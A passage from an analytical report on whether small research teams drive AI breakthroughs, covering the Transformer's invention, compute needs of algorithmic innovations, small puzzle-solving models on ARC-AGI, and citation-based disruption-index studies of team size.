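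| Advance | Earlier trend | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet error rate, 2010–2011 | 3 |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | Scores on the hardest proteins, 2012–2016 | under 2 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Best median score, 1994–2002 | 16 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Best median score, 1994–2016 | 51 |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Best median score, 2002–2016 | no meaningful figure, as the trend was almost flat |

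The last three rows are rough, because the organisers choose new proteins for each contest and some sets are harder than others. This probably makes AlphaFold 2's jump look too small, since the organisers judged the 2020 proteins harder than those of the previous few contests.

A longer record does not always make an advance look smoother. For AlexNet, the years after 2012 show that it began a faster trend. For AlphaFold 2, including the years of standstill makes the jump about three times as large. A forecaster in 2016 would have had to decide whether those years were a better guide to the future than the few recent papers on neural networks, and could not have done so from the scores alone.

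When the problem counts as solved also depends on the threshold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out that a score above 50 usually means the chain has the right overall fold. By that standard, programs in 2018 had already solved the classical problem for most proteins. A biologist who needed the positions of individual atoms would have found little of use in 2018 and a sudden solution in 2020.

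Both contests eventually stopped being useful as records of progress. The ImageNet organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25%. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, reports that the share of single-protein predictions within 1 ångström of the laboratory structure did not increase in 2024. This fits the view that the remaining differences are close to the limit of experimental accuracy.

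## The Transformer and the small laboratories trying to replace it

A year before DeepMind first entered CASP, eight researchers elsewhere in its parent company invented the Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a better way to translate text. All eight did the work at Google, though Aidan Gomez was affiliated with the University of Toronto and Illia Polosukhin had left the company by the time the paper appeared.

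Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the Transformer's central idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer worked out several of the main components. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tried many variants, while Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote new software that made the experiments much faster. The eight considered their contributions equal and listed their names in random order.

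### What attention changed

In 2017 the best translation programs mostly used recurrent networks such as the LSTM. At each step t, such a network combines the next word x with its own previous state h:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The network can't begin the fiftieth step before it has finished the forty-ninth, which wastes much of a graphics chip's capacity for parallel work. It also tends to lose connections between distant words, because information about the earlier word has to survive every step in between.

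Other groups had tried to avoid recurrence by using convolutional networks, which process all the words at once but need more operations to connect words that are further apart. Researchers also had attention, a mechanism that gives a network direct access to any word in the sentence, but they nearly always added it to a recurrent network. The Google group kept attention and removed the recurrent network.

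In a Transformer, each word gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one word's query by another word's key gives a score for how relevant the second word is to the first. The whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so each word's new representation is a weighted average of the values. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so large that training stalls. All of this consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very well.

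The main drawback of attention is that it compares every word with every other word. For a text of n words, the computation in each layer grows with n² × d, where d is the number of values used to represent each word, compared with n × d² for a recurrent network. Since d is usually several hundred, attention takes less computation than a recurrent network for sentences but more for very long texts. This is one reason researchers are still looking for a replacement.

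The larger of the two Transformers scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier result. These are BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a program's output matches human translations. On English-to-French translation, the larger Transformer scored 41.8, compared with 41.29 for a set of convolutional networks that took about 52 times as much compute to train.

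The group trained the larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, or 672 chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would have cost perhaps $1,300. The smaller model trained in 12 hours and still beat every earlier system at translating English to German.

The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, but it was already clear in training runs that many universities could afford. It improved translation scores by two BLEU points, a modest advance of the kind Christiano would expect in a crowded field. Nobody could tell from that gain that models with the same design would later write computer programs.

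### Whether the group needed Google

The Transformer supports the view that a few people can change the direction of a field. The final training runs may have cost less than flights to a conference, and they were too small to notice in industry compute totals. No government or company had planned for the result, and rival groups had spent more.

But the price of the final runs leaves out most of what Google provided. The company paid eight skilled people to work on an uncertain idea and gave them machines to test many variants that they later discarded. An independent team of eight could have afforded the chips but would have had more trouble paying the salaries. The Google team also worked alongside colleagues who had built several of the systems it was trying to beat, including one that Shazeer had worked on.

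The case therefore counts against a stronger version of the small-group view, in which the decisive people work outside the large companies, which overlook them. Google's researchers worked at the centre of the industry. But the company did not keep the advantage. It published the design, and in 2018 OpenAI used it to train its first GPT model.

### How much compute past inventions took

Whether an independent team could do something similar now depends partly on how much compute the experiments need. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. He chose methods that developers had used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on. For each method, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced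 it and noted how powerful the hardware was.

The experiments in the Transformer paper, including the variants it reports, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, used almost no FLOP by this count but needed about 600 times the computing speed of the Transformer group's machine.

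Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a legal limit. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can do in about a week at 40% of their top speed.

However, among the innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would take the same eight chips ten years. Training compute for notable models has grown faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so inventing a method takes a shrinking fraction of the compute needed to use it at full scale, but a growing share of any fixed budget.

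Part of the rise may reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. People with more chips run larger experiments, and Barnett points out that they could use less if they had to. The figures also leave out failed experiments, which papers seldom report, so they understate the compute used by a team that tries thirty designs before one works. The sample consists entirely of successes, like the case histories of flight and fission, and it covers only pretraining methods that companies made public.

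### Whether a small test predicts a large one

Scale-dependent innovations are another problem for small teams. In a guest article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson compares them with methods that help at every scale. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the literature and tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, roughly a ninth the size of the original.

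Together, three methods that help at every scale gave a compute multiplier of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which Shazeer proposed on his own in 2019, gave no training gain. It saves memory, which matters mainly in large models. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, and concludes that companies with large clusters have a considerable advantage in research.

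Davidson objects that researchers can test a method at several small sizes and extrapolate. He also notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can now afford the largest runs. Josephson accepts this as a fair point, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have.

The 99% figure supports his conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Nearly all the scale-dependent gains he found came from the Transformer and its derivatives, and the Transformer's inventors could see its advantage in runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Large clusters were necessary to get the full benefit, but not to find the method or make a convincing case for it. Methods like multi-query attention are a bigger concern for a small team, because they solve a problem that the team doesn't yet have.

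### A very small model that solves puzzles

Several recent attempts to replace the Transformer have been tested on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs contests on them and keeps some puzzles hidden so that developers can't train on them.

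*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported that HRM, a model with only 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Most of the researchers worked at Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore. They trained HRM on about 1,000 puzzles, with no pretraining on text. HRM also solved most of a set of large mazes, while several language models solved none of them.

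Sapient attributed this to a design inspired by the brain. HRM has two recurrent networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. The slow one updates only after the fast one has taken several steps. The model then uses its result as the starting point for another attempt, up to 16 times.

The announcement drew millions of views online, and ARC Prize tested the model. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on the hidden puzzles, at a cost of $1.48 per puzzle. This was lower than the public figure but impressive for such a small model. The model scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

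ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time. When it replaced the two brain-inspired networks with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the score came within about five percentage points of the original system's, even without tuning. The repeated attempts mattered far more. Allowing a second attempt during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled it.

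Most of the learning also turned out to be specific to the test. HRM trains on the example pairs from the puzzles it will be tested on, though not on the answers. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from HRM's training, its score on the public set fell only from 41% to 31%. The model identifies each puzzle by a label it learned in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM often settles on the first stable answer it reaches, even when that answer is wrong.

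HRM's developers had found something that worked but were largely wrong about why. This is common in research, and other people discovered the mistake within about two months because Sapient had published its code.

### One researcher's simpler version

Jolicoeur-Martineau developed the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) alone at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal and described it in *Less is More* (October 2025). TRM replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Training for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100s, which would cost under $900 at $3 per GPU-hour.

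The largest single improvement came from how TRM learns. HRM adjusted its parameters using only the last two steps of its calculation, on the theory that the earlier steps had already settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau, working alone with a few chips, doubted this and used a full cycle of steps instead, which raised TRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%.

Enlarging TRM from two layers to four lowered its Sudoku accuracy to 79.5%, probably because the larger network memorised the small training set. Its ARC score relies partly on brute force, since the model tries up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and takes the most common answer. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that this voting is an important part of the result.

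Other researchers have taken up the approach, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) lists at least half a dozen variants. Most of this work still concerns puzzles with a single correct answer, which are very different from what people use language models for.

Sapient has made the most ambitious attempt to go further. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter language model in under two days on 16 chips, for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 84.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. These scores are competitive with those of open models two to seven times its size, which took roughly 100 to 400 times as much compute.

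Again, the new architecture accounts for only part of the headline result. HRM-Text was trained only on questions paired with answers, instead of on ordinary text, and it could process the whole question at once. An ordinary Transformer trained in the same way with the same compute scored 53.2% on MMLU, against 40.6% for one also trained to predict the questions. So the training method contributed about 12.6 points and the architecture about 7.6. The architecture's gain is real, but the comparison is little evidence of whether it would persist at a thousand times the compute.

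TRM did not carry over as well. When Sapient trained a billion-parameter version, training became unstable. The test isn't conclusive, because Sapient develops a competing design and had reduced TRM's number of steps to keep the compute equal. But someone working only on small puzzles would have no way to see this kind of failure.

### BDH-CQ and the cost of a puzzle

In August 2026 the company Pathway announced a model that removes one of HRM's main limitations. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 150 million parameters and learns a new puzzle's rule from examples in its input, without further training. It stores information from the input in a memory that it updates during processing, then works on the answer internally instead of writing out its reasoning in words.

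BDH-CQ scored 29.5% on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Pathway calculated that each puzzle took 0.85 seconds on one chip and cost $0.0007. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, at its lowest setting, scored 34.2% for $0.04 a puzzle, or about $0.008 after OpenAI cut its prices in July. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* described the result as a possible start of a "post-transformer" era.

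The comparison favors BDH-CQ in several ways. Pathway counted only hardware rental, while OpenAI's price also has to cover its other costs and any profit. BDH-CQ was trained on ARC-style puzzles and does little else, whereas Luna is a general-purpose model. The cost figure is also unclear, because a later passage in the same paper gives about $0.0027 a puzzle for the same score. At that cost, BDH-CQ would be about three times cheaper than Luna, rather than the 11 times Pathway reports.

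The outside check was also limited. Two researchers from other organisations reproduced the score, but they co-wrote the paper and had no access to the model's parameters. Pathway keeps the training recipe secret.

Engdahl and colleagues tested the model's weaknesses more thoroughly than most developers do. The model applied new colour codes correctly in all 96 cases. It sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only one case in 24 right. It never learned to combine swapping two colours with moving a pattern. The company also reports that larger versions, with up to 600 billion parameters, improve with scale much as Transformers do, but it gives no measurements.

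The small models look very different next to the best large ones:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 score | Puzzles | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 32% | Hidden | $1.48 per puzzle |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | Public | $1.76 per puzzle |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | Public | $0.0007 to $0.0027 per puzzle |
| GPT 5.6 Luna (Low) | Undisclosed | 34.2% | Hidden | $0.04 per puzzle, later about $0.008 |
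| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Undisclosed | 98.5% | Hidden | $0.75 per million tokens read, $3.75 per million written |
| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | 98.5% | Hidden | $10 per million tokens read, $50 per million written |

The last two rows come from a list published in November by AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that tracks AI prices. HRM and TRM cost more per puzzle than their size suggests because they must train on the puzzles before answering them.

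Small teams competed more evenly with large models in 2024, when they raised the best score in the ARC contest from 33% to 55.5%. ARC Prize (2024) noted that entries using large commercial models and 1,000 times the compute were making similar progress. Two years later, general-purpose models solve almost every puzzle.

Some of that rise may come from familiarity with the test. ARC Prize (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them, which suggests that its training data contained many such puzzles. Familiarity is less likely to explain newer results. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 as a set of unfamiliar games and expected that solving them would take new ideas. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that once the model has understood a game, it usually needs about as many moves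 as a person.

### Small teams with large budgets

Investors have nevertheless put a great deal of money into finding a replacement. The best-funded new groups have few employees, and most of their founders came from leading companies or universities.

Flapping Airplanes, founded by Aidan Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector, wants to build models that need far less data. The founders estimate that people learn with 100,000 to a million times less data than current models do, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. They are willing to give up gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. GV's *Better Wings*, an investor's case for the company, says Flapping Airplanes has recruited maths olympians and high-school prodigies who have not yet absorbed the field's belief in scale.

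Flapping Airplanes started with $180 million. On 21 October 2026 it announced another $1 billion from investors including Nvidia, according to Cadena 3's *Flapping Airplanes, la startup de IA, levanta $1.000 millones* (2026). Its most concrete result so far, described in UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*, is software that keeps graphics chips busy by running several kinds of work at once. The software could make training cheaper, but it is not a new way of learning.

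Jerry Tworek, who led the work on OpenAI's first reasoning models, left in January 2026 to found Core Automation. He was reportedly seeking between $500 million and $1 billion. He wants models that need a hundredth of the data and keep learning after release. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, he also plans to automate the company's own research, so that small teams with AI agents can do what used to take a whole organisation.

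Safe Superintelligence is the project of Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three inventors. By 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, though it had not released a product. Sutskever thinks the years of easy gains from scaling are over and AI has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers", as the publication Transformer quotes him.

Sakana AI in Tokyo has published more. Its chief technology officer, Llion Jones, is one of the Transformer's eight inventors. The company raised about $135 million in November 2025, at a valuation of around $2.65 billion. In September 2026 Sakana AI (2026) announced a group for long-term research into alternatives, whose members are allowed to fail and don't have to chase test scores. One of its results is a training method, closer to how the brain might learn, that works in networks of up to 1,000 layers. Another, developed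 with Nvidia, makes ordinary Transformers run faster. None of these results yet rivals a leading language model.

These groups are small only in the number of people. The $180 million that Flapping Airplanes started with would have paid for Hinton's Canadian research programme for several centuries. If the company spent it all on renting chips at $3 an hour each, it would get about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some two million times the compute used for the Transformer paper. These companies therefore don't test Byrnes's scenario, in which a new paradigm emerges from a few people with perhaps ten chips, and their funding also makes them easy to notice.

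The investments fit Christiano's expectation that promising alternatives will attract money before they overtake the existing technology. But investors are backing reputations more than results, so forecasters have no public trend to extrapolate.

### How quickly large companies adopt outside ideas

Those who doubt that a small laboratory can overturn the industry argue that large companies will adopt whatever works. For example, Barnett traced 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five of them and taken the other twelve from other people's published work. Even five is probably too high, since developers tend to cite themselves.

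TRM spread even faster. Jolicoeur-Martineau published it in October 2025, and by early December a team from Nvidia had won that year's ARC contest with a system that included parts based on it. The team scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, about three times TRM's own score. ARC Prize expects commercial models to incorporate the general technique of repeatedly refining an answer, too.

Large companies also pursue rival approaches, and those that can afford several at once don't have to guess which will win. Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. By then, Google DeepMind had already announced plans to build large world models, according to the publication Transformer.

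If adoption is this quick, a small group's breakthrough would reach the public mostly through companies whose compute is already counted in the totals. The inventors' lead might last only months, and forecasts based on compute would be more reliable.

Companies may be worse at this than the argument assumes. Tworek had trouble getting resources for new projects at OpenAI and disagreed with its chief scientist about the direction of research, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium* (2026). He had just led one of the company's most successful projects. Jones argues that the Transformer's success has reduced the kind of freedom that produced it. Both men have companies to promote, but their complaint is plausible, because the chips a company uses for unproven ideas aren't available for improving or selling its current models.

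Most of the methods that were adopted quickly had also been published and could be added to an existing system. A replacement for gradient descent might require new software and perhaps different chips. A company that has raised $1 billion to find a better way of learning also has little reason to publish it, so its rivals would have to rediscover the method, hire the people who know it, or buy the company.

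## What citation records show about team size and field size

Citation databases are less selective than case histories. They list tens of millions of papers, most of them long forgotten, and record which earlier papers each one cites.

Studies of citation records usually measure team size by the number of authors on a paper, and field size by the number of papers published on a subject in a year. The claim that breakthroughs come from small research communities needs evidence on both.

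### The disruption index

In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed an index to show whether a patent replaces earlier inventions or builds on them. It assumes that when a new work replaces its predecessors, later authors cite it and stop citing them. The index sorts later papers into three groups:

- nᵢ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
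- nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The disruption index is then

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) ÷ (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

The disruption index, D, runs from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, and 70 of them cite none of its references while 30 cite at least one. Another 100 later papers cite its references but not the paper itself. Then D = (70 − 30) ÷ (70 + 30 + 100) = 0.2.

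*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) reports an average disruption score of 0.10 for papers that won a Nobel Prize, which puts them among the most disruptive 2%. Papers with low scores can also be important. A 1995 paper that reported producing a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted decades earlier, helped win a Nobel Prize but scored −0.58, because later authors cite it together with the work it confirmed.

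### Small teams and large teams

Wu and colleagues collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Their main team-size results cover about 24 million of the papers, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects. In all three, disruption fell as teams grew. Between teams of one and teams of 50, the average disruption ranking fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software.

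Of the papers with a single author, 8.6% were in the top 5% for disruption, compared with 1.4% of those with ten authors. But papers by large teams were cited more.

Wu and colleagues tested whether small teams' papers are more disruptive only because more original people prefer small teams. They compared papers that the same person wrote with different numbers of coauthors, adjusting for year and subject. Disruption still fell as the number of coauthors rose, and they concluded that most of the effect appears as individuals move between small and large teams. This is better evidence than a comparison of different people. It doesn't prove that adding coauthors makes a project less disruptive, though, because a scientist may take a strange idea to one colleague and join a large team for a project whose goal everyone already accepts.

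Wu and colleagues also found that small teams cite older and less popular work and receive recognition later. Hinton's group, which kept working on neural networks after they went out of fashion, fits this description well.

However, the pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computer science. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, while the study's database covered only journals. The best-known evidence for small teams is therefore weakest in computer science, the field that includes AI.

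The study also uses "small" differently from the dispute over AI. Teams of up to ten people wrote 98% of its papers, so the Transformer paper, with eight authors, would count as having a fairly large team. The study mostly compares one or two authors with eight or ten, whereas the AI dispute compares groups of about that size with companies employing thousands.

### Large fields and famous papers

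*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined field size using 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. Chu and Evans expected a large number of new papers to favour already famous ones. Overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete for attention, which may keep any of them from gaining enough followers to spread through the field.

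The citation records fit these predictions. When researchers in electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, while the share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields.

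New papers were less likely to be disruptive in large fields:

| Papers published in the field that year | Share with D above 0 | Share in the top 5% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The index itself could produce part of this pattern. A large field has more papers that could cite a paper's references without citing the paper, which raises nₖ and pushes D toward zero. That could explain some of the fall in the last column, but not the fall in the middle column, because nₖ never changes whether D is positive or negative. Longer reference lists could contribute to the fall in the middle column by raising nⱼ.

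The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that a young field may try many directions, settle on a productive one, and then grow because of it. They found that field size still mattered after they adjusted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out this explanation.

A field can keep advancing while its most-cited papers stay the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, a 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein, ranked first every year from 1982 to the end of the data. Chu and Evans accept that the field was hardly stagnant in those years.

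Their results agree with Christiano's expectation of fewer upheavals in crowded fields, but their explanation differs. He thinks competitors find and use the intermediate steps. If Chu and Evans are right, a crowded field may contain good ideas that hardly anyone has noticed, and a small group could get ahead by pursuing one. Public tests probably reduce this problem in AI. In the ImageNet contest, for example, most teams switched to neural networks within a year of AlexNet's win.

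Neither paper compares small teams in small fields with small teams in large fields, and the claim about small communities depends on that comparison. The two effects might add up, or a lone author might gain most from working on a neglected topic in a crowded field.

### Long reference lists and missing references

Suppose the paper in the worked example also cites a famous textbook, and 3,800 other later papers cite the textbook but not the paper. Its nₖ rises from 100 to 3,900, and D falls from 0.2 to 40 ÷ 4,000 = 0.01. This is below 0.0256, the cut-off Chu and Evans used for the top 5%, so the paper drops out of that group although its influence is unchanged.

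Reference lists have grown much longer. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Larger teams tend to cite more papers, and teams have grown over the same decades, so large teams could score lower on the disruption index for reasons unrelated to their ideas.

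To check whether reference lists affect the index, they compared two kinds of article published in *PNAS* from 2011 to 2015. Authors could choose the ordinary format or a longer, online-only one called *PNAS Plus*, and the journal reviewed both the same way. The longer articles had 39% more references but similar team sizes and citation counts. Their index scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for all of the average difference. Authors who chose the long format may have been doing somewhat different research, but the result supports the suspicion that reference lists distort the index.

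Missing data cause the opposite error. If a database records no references for a paper, nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that such records explained a 2023 finding that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive. The same error could exaggerate the advantage of small teams, because editorials and obituaries often have one author and few or no references.

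*Nature* published a version of this criticism in August 2026, with a reply from Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk, who had reported the decline. The critics' new title, given by Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), says more cautiously that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, the decline remained large when the three used the critics' own data, exclusions and statistical model. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. The exchange suggests that missing references exaggerate the decline but don't account for all of it. It does not settle the question of team size.

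### Team size after adjusting for references

Petersen and colleagues re-examined team size and disruption in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the number of references and citations. In the main text they report that disruption rises slightly from three authors upward, but in the abstract they describe a very small decline that reverses at eight authors. The effect is close to zero in both accounts, and teams of 2 and 25 differed by only 0.09 standard deviations. They also argue that percentiles make the original result look bigger than it is, because most disruption scores are so close to zero that a tiny change can move a paper past millions of others.

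Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the re-analysis had counted only five years of citations. They reproduced the positive result with a five-year limit, but when they allowed ten years or more, larger teams again scored lower. They attribute this to the slow recognition of small teams' work, which a short limit would miss.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out which analytical choices caused the disagreement. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, varying the definition of the index, the citation period, the adjustments and the treatment of outliers. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 versions, and large teams in 38. The remaining 60 showed no significant difference.

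They then removed versions of the analysis they considered hard to defend, such as those counting only five years of citations or not comparing each author's papers with one another. Of the 60 versions left, 58 favoured small teams. But on average, going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by only about 5% of a standard deviation. The gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile was six times as large. Their sample was mostly biology and medicine, because they kept only papers whose references were all in the database.

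This is good evidence that the average effect is too small to matter much. It is less informative about breakthroughs, which are extreme cases. Teams of different sizes can have nearly the same average score and still differ greatly in how often they produce exceptional papers, as in the sixfold gap between single authors and teams of ten. But missing references also distort extreme scores the most.

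### The rival index of October 2026

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, reach the opposite conclusion from about 47 million papers. They first deleted references at random from papers by two or more authors until their reference lists matched those of single-author papers in length. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. This test may overcorrect, because deleting references raises the disruption score, D, and only papers with two or more authors lost any.

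They also proposed a new index, 1D, which calculates disruption against one reference at a time and averages the results, so a long reference list no longer produces a large nₖ. On this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

The researchers tested the new index, 1D, on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. Given a random recognised paper and a random ordinary one, 1D ranks the recognised paper higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection. The original index does so 26% to 79% of the time, and it does worse than guessing on two of the six collections.

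*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), a reply published the same month, shows that averaging over references creates a different bias. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a paper, but only 100 cite a particular one of its references. Even if all 100 of the papers citing that reference also cite the paper, its score against the reference is (900 − 100) ÷ 1,000 = 0.8. An obscure reference therefore gives a high score however much the paper drew on it, and most reference lists contain many obscure references.

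Lin and colleagues calculate a score of −0.55 for the Bose–Einstein paper on the original index and +0.61 on the new index, 1D. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on 1D. The new index seems to identify important papers well but no longer distinguish developing an idea from displacing it. It may also partly measure fame, since heavily cited papers have an advantage in the calculation and larger teams receive slightly more citations.

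Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references, a method that does not require deleting any papers. Papers with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5% with the lowest D. This supports only the half of the original claim about large teams, suggesting that they more often produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas. A forecaster looking for breakthroughs also needs to know whether small teams produce more of the papers with the highest D.

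The results so far depend heavily on the method:

| Study | Main feature of the method | Disruption as teams grow |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Original index, comparing each author's own papers | Falls |
| Petersen and colleagues | Adjusts for references and citations, five-year limit | Hardly changes |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Similar adjustments, ten years or more | Falls |
| Leibel and Bornmann | 60 versions of the analysis | Falls very slightly |
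| Huang and Xie | New index, one reference at a time | Rises |

### Studies of AI research

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses conference papers, which the original study lacked, to compare AI research from 1995 to 2020 by where the authors worked. Papers by industry teams scored about 42% higher on disruption than papers by academic teams. Academic papers were more novel, meaning they cited more unusual combinations of earlier work.

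They found that papers with more authors received more citations and were more novel, after adjusting for subfield and the authors' seniority. They did not report the same adjusted analysis for disruption, so their results don't directly test Wu and colleagues' claim. Liang and colleagues suggest that industry's advantage comes from its data, computing power and staff. By 2022, industry teams were producing 25 of the notable models in their sample and academic teams were producing two.

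Benchmark records come closer to measuring what AI systems can do than citation records do. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes work by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, who studied 25 popular AI tests and found that long-term collaborations between universities and large technology companies dominated the jumps in the best scores. This is evidence against the view that outsiders make most of the visible jumps, though a small group could still have had the main idea in each case.

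### Citations and capabilities

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, argue that D mainly shows whether a paper has displaced the best-known work it cites. It does not measure how much better the new method is. A method that makes models 1% more efficient could score close to 1 if everyone adopts it and stops citing its predecessor, while a tenfold gain could score below zero if later papers keep citing the method it improved.

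Secret work leaves no citation record, so researchers cannot use citations to count the people behind the unpublished advances in Claude Mythos Preview or score their work. As AI companies publish less, citation records will cover a smaller share of the most important research.

Wu and colleagues' figures, even if they are right, are little help in picking out a future breakthrough. The top 5% of their sample contains about 1.2 million papers, very few of which changed a field as the Transformer did. A single-author paper has an 8.6% chance of being in that group, compared with 5% for papers overall. The true chance for a small project is probably lower, because the study left out uncited papers, about a third of the total, and projects that never led to a paper.

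The scores also come too late for most forecasts. If Lin and colleagues are right that it takes ten years of citations to score small teams' papers fairly, then the Transformer paper, published in 2017, will not have a reliable score until 2027.

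## How well forecasters have foreseen breakthroughs

Forecasters can't wait ten years for citations to come in. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that part of what they attempt is impossible anyway. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, sets out the argument of his 1957 book in three main steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
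3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

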